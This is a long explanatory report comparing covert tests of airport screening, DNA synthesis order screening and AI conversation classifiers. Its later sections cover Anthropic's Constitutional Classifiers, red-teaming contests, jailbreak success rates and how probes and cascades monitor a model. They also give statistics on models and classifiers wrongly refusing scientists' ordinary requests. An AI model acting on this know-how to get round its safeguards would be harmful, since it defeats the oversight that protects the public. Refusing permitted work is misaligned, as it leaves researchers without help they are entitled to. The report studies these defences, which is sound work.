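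GAO's auditors saw some likely reasons when they watched tests in person. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener told them that colleagues often recognised the test bag, because the testers always used the same one. Screeners passed every local test that GAO watched and failed many of the headquarters ones. Meanwhile, TSA was reporting the local detection rates to the White House budget office as a measure of its performance. (Local and headquarters results did agree for checked baggage, perhaps because the people who screen those bags don't see who brought them.)

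A classifier trained on examples that closely resemble the test set may do well for much the same reason as a screener who has seen the bag before.

Zenko, in *How Not to Red Team*, argues from the earlier contractor tests that probes should be independent and unannounced. Testers who feel a professional bond with the people they test may want them to succeed, and can unintentionally give themselves away. GAO's later findings also support separating testers from screeners. They are less clear on whether testers must come from another organisation, since GAO judged the tests by Inspection, which is also part of TSA, to be sound.

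Inspection redesigned its tests in 2016. It chose airports at random within size categories, limited how soon a tester could return to the same airport, and told the local director only just before a test began. It tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because screeners tell each other about tests. It set the rules for discarding data in advance and required a confidence interval for every detection rate. One of its scenarios had 280 trials, four times as many as the leaked 2015 set. At a 4% detection rate, that many trials would narrow the confidence interval to about 2% to 7%.

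Internal testers can also find failures. According to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, Roth told Congress that his results didn't surprise TSA, because its own tests had shown similar failures. The stronger case for outside testers may be that an agency can easily withhold its own bad results.

Well-run tests can still fail to cover the right threats. TSA's 2016 risk assessment included 20 attack scenarios involving its expedited lanes for low-risk passengers, but only one of the 30 scenarios that Security Operations planned to test the following year used such a lane. Security Operations managers chose the scenarios mainly by professional judgment. In April 2019, TSA linked the choice to its risk assessments. According to later updates to GAO's *Aviation Security*, TSA also concluded that neither its local nor its headquarters test results were reliable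 enough for national analysis. In 2020 it introduced a programme to track detection of certain items over time at selected airports.

### Weaknesses that stayed open

Tests improve security only if someone fixes the weaknesses they find. From 2015, TSA's Inspection office submitted nine weaknesses to a new TSA process for getting them fixed. By September 2018, the process had fixed none. TSA had closed one after two years because the relevant office had changed its policy. Johnson's *Aviation Security* (2019), GAO's testimony to Congress in June 2019, reported that the other eight were still open after 13 to 39 months. Three of the nine had waited four to seven months for TSA to decide who was responsible for them.

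The record is a little better than it sounds, because TSA had put temporary measures in place for some of the eight, and only three of the original nine directly concerned passenger or baggage screening. TSA also set deadlines for the process in June 2019, but the problem was old. GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) had already found that TSA had no systematic way to make sure it considered its testers' recommendations. In 2016, GAO found that headquarters neither required local staff to act on national recommendations from the tests nor tracked whether they did. Spending did not reliably help either. Roth said that checked baggage screening had not improved between his office's 2009 and 2014 reports, despite an investment of more than $550 million.

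TSA has sometimes used test results to improve screening. In early 2016, Security Operations analysed covert test results and found that X-ray operators struggled with certain kinds of object. It tried new procedures at several airports, saw detection improve, and introduced them nationwide.

Roth's most worrying finding in 2015 was that his auditors had "found layers of security simply missing". In a related example, he said that TSA had been letting some passengers into its expedited lanes at random, without assessing their risk, and that the extra checks planned to compensate were often absent. The Washington Times (2015) reports that TSA's new head, Peter Neffenger, ended the random selection that September and blamed the agency's wider problems on putting speed ahead of security. An estimate of the checkpoint's strength based on its written procedures would have included checks that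 staff often didn't carry out.

### What a leaky checkpoint might still prevent

The main reply to these results is that a checkpoint can also deter people. Someone who expects to be searched may abandon a plan before reaching the checkpoint, and covert tests don't measure this. Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation, makes this case in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026). He points to the introduction of universal passenger and baggage screening in January 1973. Hijackings of US carriers fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, although the screening was primitive.

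Rahmanan notes that screening doesn't explain all of this striking drop. The drop also followed a change from screening some passengers to screening everyone, so it is weak evidence about the value of raising a checkpoint's detection rate from 4% to 20%. Schneier, who coined the phrase "security theater" to describe TSA, credits reinforced cockpit doors and passengers who fight back for most of the improvement in flight safety since 2001. Price replies that passengers may not realise that a hijacking is under way, and that future attackers could bring guns or explosives, and a locked cockpit door doesn't stop a bomb in the cabin.

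TSA has struggled to settle the argument with data. In 2017 GAO recommended that it look for ways to measure how much its passenger security deters attacks, and the department agreed. The United States has had no second September 11, even though the 95% failure rate has been public since June 2015. Perhaps very few people were trying, or would-be attackers still thought the risk of getting caught was too high, or other defences may have stopped them. The absence of such an attack fits all three explanations, so it can't show how much the checkpoint contributed.

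Intelligence work offers some firmer examples of attacks stopped before the checkpoint. Roth credited it with foiling plots that screening couldn't have detected, including the 2006 plan to blow up transatlantic airliners and the 2010 attempt to send bombs on cargo planes. But he also noted that intelligence agencies had not known of 17 of the 19 September 11 hijackers, and that the man who tried to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 was on no watch list, although parts of the intelligence community knew of him. Terrorist groups can recruit people because they have no record. Roth concluded that intelligence should guide checkpoint screening but couldn't replace it, and that every passenger still needed some kind of screening.

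## How well does screening of DNA orders hold up under test?

Companies that make DNA to order screen much as AI developers do. Software checks each order, and staff follow up the suspicious ones. In a covert test published in 2026, 36 of 38 companies shipped DNA from a pandemic virus, and only one asked for proof that the customer was authorised to receive it. Yet the industry's software flags more than 95% of dangerous sequences in tests on a fixed set of examples. Both results can be right, because a company can recognise a dangerous order and still ship it.

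### Why DNA companies screen their orders

A researcher who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, known as a provider, which makes the DNA and posts it. Nearly all orders are harmless, and many are for vaccines and diagnostic tests. But in 2002 scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made working poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from a live sample. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how companies began to screen orders around the time of that experiment. In 2006 a Guardian reporter showed how patchy the screening was by having a piece of smallpox DNA, designed to be as harmless as possible, delivered to a house in London.

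No law required the companies to screen orders. They did so partly for safety and partly to protect themselves, since a disaster traced to synthetic DNA would wreck their market. They also hoped to influence any rules that governments might write.

Providers first use software to compare the ordered sequence with databases of DNA from regulated pathogens and toxins. Under a protocol that the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, adopted in 2009, a human expert reviews each match and accepts the order, accepts it subject to more checks on the customer, or rejects it. Here too, catching more dangerous orders tends to mean more false positives, as Berman (2026) notes in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

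The other check is on the customer. According to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, recent standards agree that providers should verify every customer's identity. If an order contains a sequence of concern, meaning one that could help someone make a dangerous biological agent, the standards also call for verifying that the customer and the intended use are legitimate. Legitimacy is hard to verify because a malicious customer may work at a respectable institution or pose as someone who does.

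Providers carry out the more demanding customer checks only when their screening software flags a sequence. If the software misses a dangerous sequence, nobody asks the customer what it is for. A provider with excellent customer checks and poor software may therefore never use those checks on dangerous orders.

Expert review is also expensive. In 2009 two of the largest DNA makers proposed a faster, cheaper system that would compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences, without human analysis. Critics said it would be less effective than what many firms were already doing, and its backers dropped it within months. DNA has become much cheaper to make while experts are still expensive, so the pressure on costs has continued. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* names cost as a major barrier to wider screening.

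### Thirty-six shipments

In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) tested 38 DNA providers with the knowledge of law enforcement. They ordered DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, and also ordered DNA for the toxin ricin from some providers. They designed the orders so that a provider following US government guidance would detect them. The guidance also advised providers to contact the customer's biosafety officer about such orders. The customer had no laboratory and no publications in molecular biology.

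Of the 38 providers, 36 shipped. Only one of them asked for evidence of authorisation from a third party. It asked because it had spotted the ricin, and it shipped the influenza DNA without comment.

The researchers placed new orders with eight American firms several weeks after their law enforcement contacts had expected to finish speaking to every provider. The new orders were easier to recognise than the first ones, but all eight firms shipped them, and none asked for authorisation, verified the customer's identity or reported the order to the authorities.

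If the two providers that didn't ship count as catches, screening stopped 5% of the first orders, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 18%. Edison and colleagues don't say why those two sent nothing, so the true number could be lower. The interval is also calculated as if the 38 providers were independent and representative, which they weren't. Some share a database of dangerous sequences, so they may miss the same ones, and the test left out Chinese providers, which by one estimate hold 40% of the world market.

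The result looks very similar to the 4% detection rate from the 2015 airport tests, but it doesn't measure detection alone. A DNA provider may recognise a dangerous sequence and still ship it because the sale is legal, whereas an airport screener who finds a mock bomb has no reason to hand it back. All of these sales were legal, because US restrictions on certain DNA from listed pathogens and toxins didn't cover the DNA ordered.

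Edison and colleagues acknowledge that their test could not show whether most providers failed to detect the sequences or detected them and chose not to check the customer. Several firms later told the researchers that they had detected the orders but shipped them because the DNA was legal and, as supplied, harmless.

### Failing to detect and failing to act

A provider stops a dangerous order only if it detects the order and then acts on what it has found:

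share of orders stopped = share detected × share of detections acted on

The 38-provider test gives a rough value for the left-hand side, but very different combinations on the right would produce it.

| Orders detected | Detections acted on | Orders stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 100% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| 95% | 5.5% | 5.3% |

Providers need better software in the case shown in the first row, but in the last row even perfect detection would raise the share of orders stopped only from 5.3% to 5.5%.

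Some evidence suggests that the software could detect many of these orders. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports a test in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, sent a blinded set of sequences to the developers of several screening tools. Every tool detected more than 95% of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97% of all the sequences correctly. Many of the disagreements came from different definitions of a sequence of concern, which are as much a matter of policy as of software.

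That was a static test of basic performance, so we can't assume the 95% applies to orders that testers designed to challenge a screen. It also measured the tools, and providers don't all use good tools or use them in the same way. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2024 study, based on 18 interviews, which found that the sensitivity of screening varied between companies and attributed this to a lack of standardised oversight. The explanation for the 38 providers probably lies between the first and last rows, with some firms missing the orders and others shipping them knowingly.

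The firms repeatedly told Edison and colleagues that holding legal orders for outside confirmation would lose them customers to less careful competitors. In an invented example, a firm flags 1,000 orders a year, and all but one come from real researchers. If the firm holds every flagged order and 5% of the delayed researchers switch to another supplier, it loses about 50 customers to stop one order that it could lawfully have shipped. All the firms might be better off if they all had to check, but a firm that checks alone loses customers to the others.

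The DNA firms could have stopped an order by not sending it, whereas the Coast Guard lacked the ships to chase most of the illegal fishing vessels it detected. AI developers can likewise refuse requests that are suspicious but lawful, but they have to decide how many honest customers they are willing to annoy.

### How much weight the test can bear

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium called the study misleading. According to Epstein and colleagues, it replied that the companies knew the orders were linked to prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and that its members had screened the sequences and the customer correctly. If so, it was reasonable for companies to ship some of the orders, since they were supplying a trusted institution.

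This objection is hard to reconcile with Edison and colleagues' description of the customer, which had no laboratory. Even if the consortium is right about what the firms knew, only one of the 36 that shipped followed the guidance's advice to ask a third party to confirm that the customer was authorised. But the objection does point to a general difficulty with covert tests, which is that recognising the test or the tester can change how people perform. Airport screeners who spot a test may do better than usual, whereas DNA firms may relax and do worse if they recognise the tester as a respectable scientist.

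The test was also run well before it was published. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes the team's earlier account, which describes screening in October 2023. Some operators of commercial screening systems have since told the researchers that they would update their software. The 5% figure is therefore a poor guide to what the same firms would do in late 2026.

Buying the DNA is also only one step towards a weapon. Turning it into an infectious virus takes further skilled work, and the researchers made no virus. They think the 1918 strain is unlikely to cause a pandemic today, because related strains have given people some immunity, but they calculate that even a 10% chance of one would mean several million deaths on average. Some biosecurity specialists have long argued that hands-on skill is a bigger obstacle than access to DNA. If they are right, it is less alarming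 that dangerous orders can get past screening, but the screening itself is no more reliable.

### What happened when France publicised its rules

If firms ship dangerous orders because the law lets them, changing the law should change what they do. Edison and colleagues think this happened in France. A 2023 French regulation restricts certain DNA from listed pathogens and toxins and makes violators criminally liable. After the rules became widely known in 2024, use of screening tools rose markedly among providers that served French researchers and had previously declined to adopt even free tools.

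The researchers call this a natural experiment, and the comparison is sensible. They say that the increase was specific to firms with French customers. Other events in 2024 could also have made providers more careful, including new US rules and the first reports of the MIT test, but those should have affected providers everywhere.

The researchers don't report how many firms changed or by how much. Esvelt helped found the SecureDNA Foundation, which offers a free screening tool. This probably gave the team a good view of who was adopting such tools, but it also gives Esvelt an interest in the outcome. Installing a tool improves a firm's detection but doesn't necessarily stop any orders. The French case is therefore decent evidence that legal duties get firms to screen, but weaker evidence that this keeps dangerous orders from arriving. The researchers also say that the French rules still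 have gaps.

### How quickly developers repaired a known gap

Developers of screening software have closed a gap in detection much faster than governments have closed the legal one. AI protein design tools can produce new versions of a known toxin whose sequences look quite different from the natural one. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether screening software would still recognise these versions. At first, some tools could not detect them reliably. Developers wrote and deployed patches during the project, and by the end the tools detected an average of 97% of them.

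That 97% detection rate covers only the redesigned sequences that computer measures rated more likely to work like the natural protein. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 redesigns, the measures might rate 400 as more likely to work. Software with a 97% detection rate would flag 388 of these and miss 12, and the other 600 wouldn't count toward the rate. The number of working sequences missed could be lower than 12 if some of those 12 don't actually work, or higher if some of the other 600 do.

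The figure is also an average across tools. If four tools detected 100%, 100%, 100% and 88% of the sequences, their mean would be 97%, but an adversary who knew which provider relied on the weakest tool could order from that provider and face a detection rate of 88%.

Wittmann and colleagues tested the patched software's detection by computer. They did not measure whether a provider would check the customer or refuse to ship. Epstein and colleagues describe the software as flagging all but 3% of malicious "sequence orders", which makes the study sound more like the MIT test than it was.

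Within those limits, the repair is impressive, because a single research project found the weakness, wrote the patches and got them into use. TSA was far slower to fix the weaknesses its testers found at airports. Software is easier to change than a checkpoint, because a developer can write one patch and send it to every company that uses the tool. The project also brought together Microsoft, developers of screening software and DNA companies, so the people who found the problem were working with those who could fix it.

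The defenders also found the weakness themselves, so they knew exactly what to fix and could work on it before describing it in public. When an adversary finds a weakness and keeps quiet, nobody starts on a patch until the misuse is noticed. The speed of this repair is therefore a good guide to how fast defenders can respond to a known gap, but it gives little indication of how long an unknown one might stay open.

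Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tried a harder version of the test on four recently patched tools. Two detected the sequences robustly without further changes, and the other two did better after upgrades. Horvitz, who also worked on the original study, concludes that the tools are effective but that developers urgently need other approaches to keep up with AI-enabled risks.

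Some of the strongest supporters of DNA screening share this worry. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) set out the plans of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds DNA security work. They say that advances in AI may make many current screening protocols inadequate unless they are patched further, and that screening could one day prove less robust than they had hoped. They remain optimistic that new algorithms and policies can keep it effective.

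Developers patched the screening software within one project, but the eight firms in the MIT retest kept shipping even after law enforcement had probably spoken to them. The US government did not issue rules with outside verification and penalties until November 2026.

### Stress tests without published results

A better covert test would show where in the process a dangerous order gets through. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US non-profit, has designed a test that might do this. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a plan to send providers orders from different kinds of customer for sequences with different levels of risk. If a provider questions a suspicious customer's order for a harmless sequence but not the same customer's order for a dangerous one, its software is the likely problem. If it questions the dangerous order but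 accepts any explanation, the problem is its follow-up.

EBRC planned the tests for 2024 and 2025, with funding from Sentinel Bio. No results appear to be public as of December 2026. EBRC planned to brief the industry and other interested groups with an anonymised report. Anonymity would keep attackers from using the report to find the weakest providers, and it might encourage providers to cooperate. It would also keep customers from using the report to choose better providers, which might have given the worse ones a reason to improve.

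In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to develop a way to stress-test DNA screening, but the department had not produced one when President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. Later that year EBRC (2025) urged the government to support trusted third parties in running stress tests that cover the whole process from order to delivery.

Sentinel Bio wants 90% of providers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic red-teaming by 2030. This ambitious target covers only detection, so a provider could count towards it and still ship the orders it had identified as dangerous.

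### The rules as of December 2026

The United States relied on voluntary guidance for screening DNA orders from 2010. In 2024 the Biden administration drew up a rule that federally funded researchers could buy only from providers that screened orders, but it would have relied on the providers' own attestations. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025 and promised a replacement within 90 days.

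The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months after that deadline. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains how it works. Institutions with federal funding for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use a screening system that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

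Two of the changes address problems seen in the MIT test. The operators of verified screening systems will report flagged orders to federal authorities themselves, which will make it harder for a supplier to ship a flagged order without reporting it. NIST will also red-team both the screening systems and the suppliers, which would give the government its own evidence of whether screening works. Whether these changes stop orders like those in the MIT test will depend partly on which sequences NIST lists. The policy won't be in full force until October 2027.

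Funding for this testing is uncertain, because NIST's duties under the policy depend on available funds. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but points out that NIST has much to do in little time and may not get the money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thinks screening is necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

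Rules elsewhere are mostly weaker or unfinished. The table draws on NTI's account of the US policy, Edison and colleagues' account of the French rules, and the survey in Mehta and Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026).

| Place | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Issued November 2026, in full force October 2027 | Federally funded buyers must use certified suppliers |
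| European Union | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 | All sellers would have to screen, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue |
| United Kingdom | Guidance published October 2024 | Nothing, since the guidance is voluntary |
| France | In force | Restricts certain DNA from listed agents, with criminal liability |
| New Zealand | Bill stalled | Would make screening mandatory |

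Most countries do not explicitly require providers to screen DNA orders, as Berman notes. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have publicly identifiable screening. However, Beal and Alexanian (2025) say in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* that more than 50 countries have export rules that make screening necessary, and that these rules are the main means of enforcement in most places. Regulators penalise a provider only if they find that it has shipped dangerous DNA abroad without a licence, so the rules may not cover domestic sales at all.

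The weakness of these rules also matters to AI developers, because some who build AI tools for biology assume that strong DNA screening will be in place as a backstop.

The new US policy doesn't bind privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 by Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar would extend mandatory screening to every company that sells synthetic DNA to US customers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, it would also set up audits and adversarial tests. The House has its own bill, and NTI wants Congress to merge the two early in its next term. Major US DNA companies have endorsed legislation for the whole market, which makes sense if each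 is willing to check suspicious orders as long as its competitors must too.

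## How do classifiers screen AI conversations, and what do they cost ordinary users?

AI developers train classifiers to recognise harmful requests and answers. They can't check conversations against a list, as DNA companies check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, because people can ask for the same information in countless ways. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. By the company's own measurements, the version it described in January 2026 refuses 0.05% of traffic and adds about 1% to the cost of running a model, and its testers found one serious break in 198,000 attempts. These are good results, but the refusals probably fall mostly on scientists, and a single break is too few to show how much the system has improved.

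### From written rules to a blocked answer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Its developers began with a constitution, a plain-English list of what the model may and may not help with. The constitution for chemical weapons, for example, permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids helping to acquire or purify restricted chemicals. The permitted topics are essential because they teach the classifier not to refuse everything that mentions a chemical.

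The developers then had a language model with no training in refusal turn the rules into training examples, by writing requests on each topic and both harmful and harmless answers. They translated and reworded these examples, put some into the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new attacks. They also added harmless conversations collected from contractors. To cover a new danger, they can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real cases of misuse. The International AI Safety Report raised the problem that developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it. Generating examples partly solves this problem, but only for attacks that a person or a model can think of in advance.

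The developers trained two classifiers on this material. One scores the request. The other scores the answer while the model is writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, and the system stops at the first token where

estimated probability of harm > threshold

Users can read an answer as it appears, but the system can't take back what they have already read, and a single false alarm cuts off a harmless answer partway through.

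To set the thresholds, the developers first decided how many false alarms they would accept. They allowed refusals to rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They set other limits for single questions and for a benchmark designed to expose unnecessary refusals. They then searched for the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits.

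Larger classifiers and more training data improved detection at a fixed false positive rate. A developer can therefore improve detection either by using more computing power or by accepting more false alarms.

### The 2025 results came from different versions

Anthropic's 2025 results cover two versions of its system. A prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of red teaming, while a later version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power.

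For the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to a contest with prizes of up to $15,000, and 183 actively participated. They had to find one approach that would get a guarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent a total of 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of about 3,200 to 7,400.

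The researchers graded the answers against checklists drawn from those of a model without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average, and a jailbreak counted as universal only if it succeeded on all ten questions. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten, although nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five.

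They focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need reliable help at many steps. Suppose a project needs ten detailed answers and an adversary has a 60% chance of getting each one, roughly the best tester's success rate. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the adversary can't fill the gaps from a textbook or another model.

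The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate the researchers call impractically high.

The later version covered only chemical weapons, and the researchers tested it on synthetic attacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% with the classifiers added. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is about 19 extra refusals, too few to rule out chance.

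| Version | Weapons covered | Test | Result | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | More than 3,000 hours of red teaming | No universal jailbreak | About 44% |
| Later version, narrow rules | Chemical | Synthetic attacks | 4.4% succeeded | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Later version, wide rules | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Sample of the testers' old queries | Under 0.5% succeeded | About 1.74% |

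The last row suggests that better training greatly eased the trade-off between detection and false alarms, since refusals fell from 44% to 1.74% while fewer attacks succeeded. But the testers had aimed those attacks at the prototype, and nobody had yet tried to adapt to the later version.

In February 2025 Anthropic ran a public demo that challenged people to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the demo, similar to the time spent attacking the prototype.

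The demo was easier than real misuse in two ways. Participants had an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, which a novice would struggle to judge, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it would normally have patched them. But a real adversary could keep going for longer than a week.

### Judging an answer beside its request

The first version used separate classifiers to score the request and the answer. Further testing showed that this was a weakness, because some answers look harmless without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced both with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer in the context of the whole conversation.

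Red teamers found two serious breaks in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier, about half the rate for the older design, which had 13 in 695,000. However, the exchange classifier checked answers with a larger model, and the screening needed 50% more computing power than before.

### How a cheap first check cuts the cost

Most conversations are plainly harmless, so it is wasteful to run an expensive classifier on all of them. Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade instead. A cheap check scores all the traffic, and an expensive one scores only what the cheap check flags:

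cost per conversation = cost of first check + share escalated × cost of second check

In an intermediate version, the first check used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second check uses 1 unit of compute, that version averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per conversation. In the final version, the first check uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the average is about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much.

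The first check in the final version is a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it produces a long list of numbers called activations, which it normally uses and then discards. The probe turns them into a score:

score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from training examples, and b is a constant. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each activation. For a mid-sized open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

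A probe that reacted to single tokens would raise many false alarms, so the system averages the scores of neighbouring tokens. Some conversations start innocently and turn harmful later. Because the label "harmful" applies to the whole conversation, a simple training method would teach the probe to score the innocent opening as harmful too. The researchers avoided this by giving most weight during training to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful.

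In a test on about 7,000 exchanges recorded from red teamers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe, which was nearly as good as the separate classifier. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. For an escalated conversation, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

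The final system costs about a fortieth as much as running the original exchange classifier on everything. The cascade accounts for about an 18-fold reduction, because it escalates only 5.5% of traffic (1 ÷ 0.055). The rest of the saving comes from newer models and more efficient software, which would have made a single classifier cheaper too. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added cost at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the 23.7% from 2025, which was relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

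A cascade also lets the first check raise more false alarms, because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In the final system, only about one escalated query in 110 ended in a refusal. If the probe had refused everything it flagged, it would have blocked about one query in 18. But the second check can't catch anything the first one misses, so developers have to set the first threshold low.

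### One break in 198,000 attempts

In the 2026 tests, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with each answer scoring at least half as much as an unguarded model's. They reported an attack as a universal jailbreak only if it did this for all eight. In an estimated 1,736 hours of work on the final system, testers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak.

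These definitions do not count some worrying outcomes as breaks, such as an attack that gets complete answers to five of the eight questions. Elsewhere, the paper defines a universal jailbreak more loosely, as one that works on a majority of the target questions. The single high-risk vulnerability seems to meet that definition.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million attempts | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
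|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer checks | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest rate of breaks, but the number of breaks is small. If it were no better than the oldest design, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 breaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. This estimate treats the attempts as independent and the older rate as exact. The tests also differed. The guarded model changed, and before testing the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top prize to $35,000, gave testers sample questions with their checklists, and replaced four of the eight target questions. The system has probably improved, but these data don't show by how much.

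A system may have universal jailbreaks even if testers find none. The testers in Anthropic's prize programme found none for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The time it takes to break the classifiers may be a better guide to what a determined adversary can do than the success rate per attempt. Thirty hours is well within the two weeks that Clymer and colleagues used as the minimum for a serious attempt at misuse. But getting past the classifiers can make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues measured this for two attacks on the older design. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under the other. The difference between the attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that adversaries could find others that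 reduce accuracy less.

Some failures came from outside the classifiers. During the contest to break the prototype, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers found that a software fault was sending testers up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues also found bugs that let harmful answers through, and recommend testing the system end to end. Roth's auditors had found a similar problem at airports, where some planned layers of security were missing.

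### Who gets refused by mistake

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a December 2025 trial in which Anthropic ran the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, which scores conversations without blocking them. Some of the flagged queries may have been real misuse, so the false positive rate could be a little lower than 0.05%.

Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of the first system. In a closer comparison in the paper, the researchers' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refused less than the final system. Anthropic seems to have accepted slightly more refusals in return for a system that needs much less compute.

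For the hypothetical service with 10 million conversations, a rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals. Most people would never get one, but refusals aren't spread evenly, because a classifier trained to recognise weapons chemistry will make most of its mistakes on chemistry questions. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, and the probe in the 2026 system flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifier did.

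A low average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose that working biologists and chemists account for 1% of the invented service's conversations but half of all refusals. Their refusal rate would be 2.5%, about a hundred times everyone else's. A scientist who had 40 conversations a week would get about one refusal a week, which is often enough to make a rival's model attractive.

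OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives figures for biology, though they cover refusals by the model itself, not by its classifiers. The model safely handled 99.8% of the most dangerous biology requests, up from 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, up from 1.1%. Because misuse is so rare, the increase in wrongful refusals probably affects many more requests than the improvement in handling dangerous ones.

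The card also reports a test of 156 questions that biologists with PhDs wrote about errors in procedures they had used themselves. GPT-6 Astra scored 48%, or 63% if refusals counted as correct, which implies that it refused about 15% of the questions. OpenAI uses this test to look for dangerous skills, so the questions aren't a random sample of what biologists ask, but a scientist trying to work out why an experiment failed might well ask something similar.

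Security researchers have the same problem, because finding a flaw to fix it involves much of the same work as finding it to exploit it. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, the model refuses most of the security requests that it would normally allow despite their potential for misuse. One mistaken risk rating could therefore lead to a long series of refusals. Approved defenders can get fuller access through a separate programme.

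### What OpenAI and Google disclose

OpenAI also combines the model's own refusals with monitors outside it. It trains the model and the monitors separately so that they are less likely to fail on the same requests. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the systems OpenAI described in 2025 also used a cascade, but their first check looked for a topic, such as biology, whereas Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak. A topic check is harder to avoid by making a request sound innocent, but it also sends a biologist's ordinary questions to the second check.

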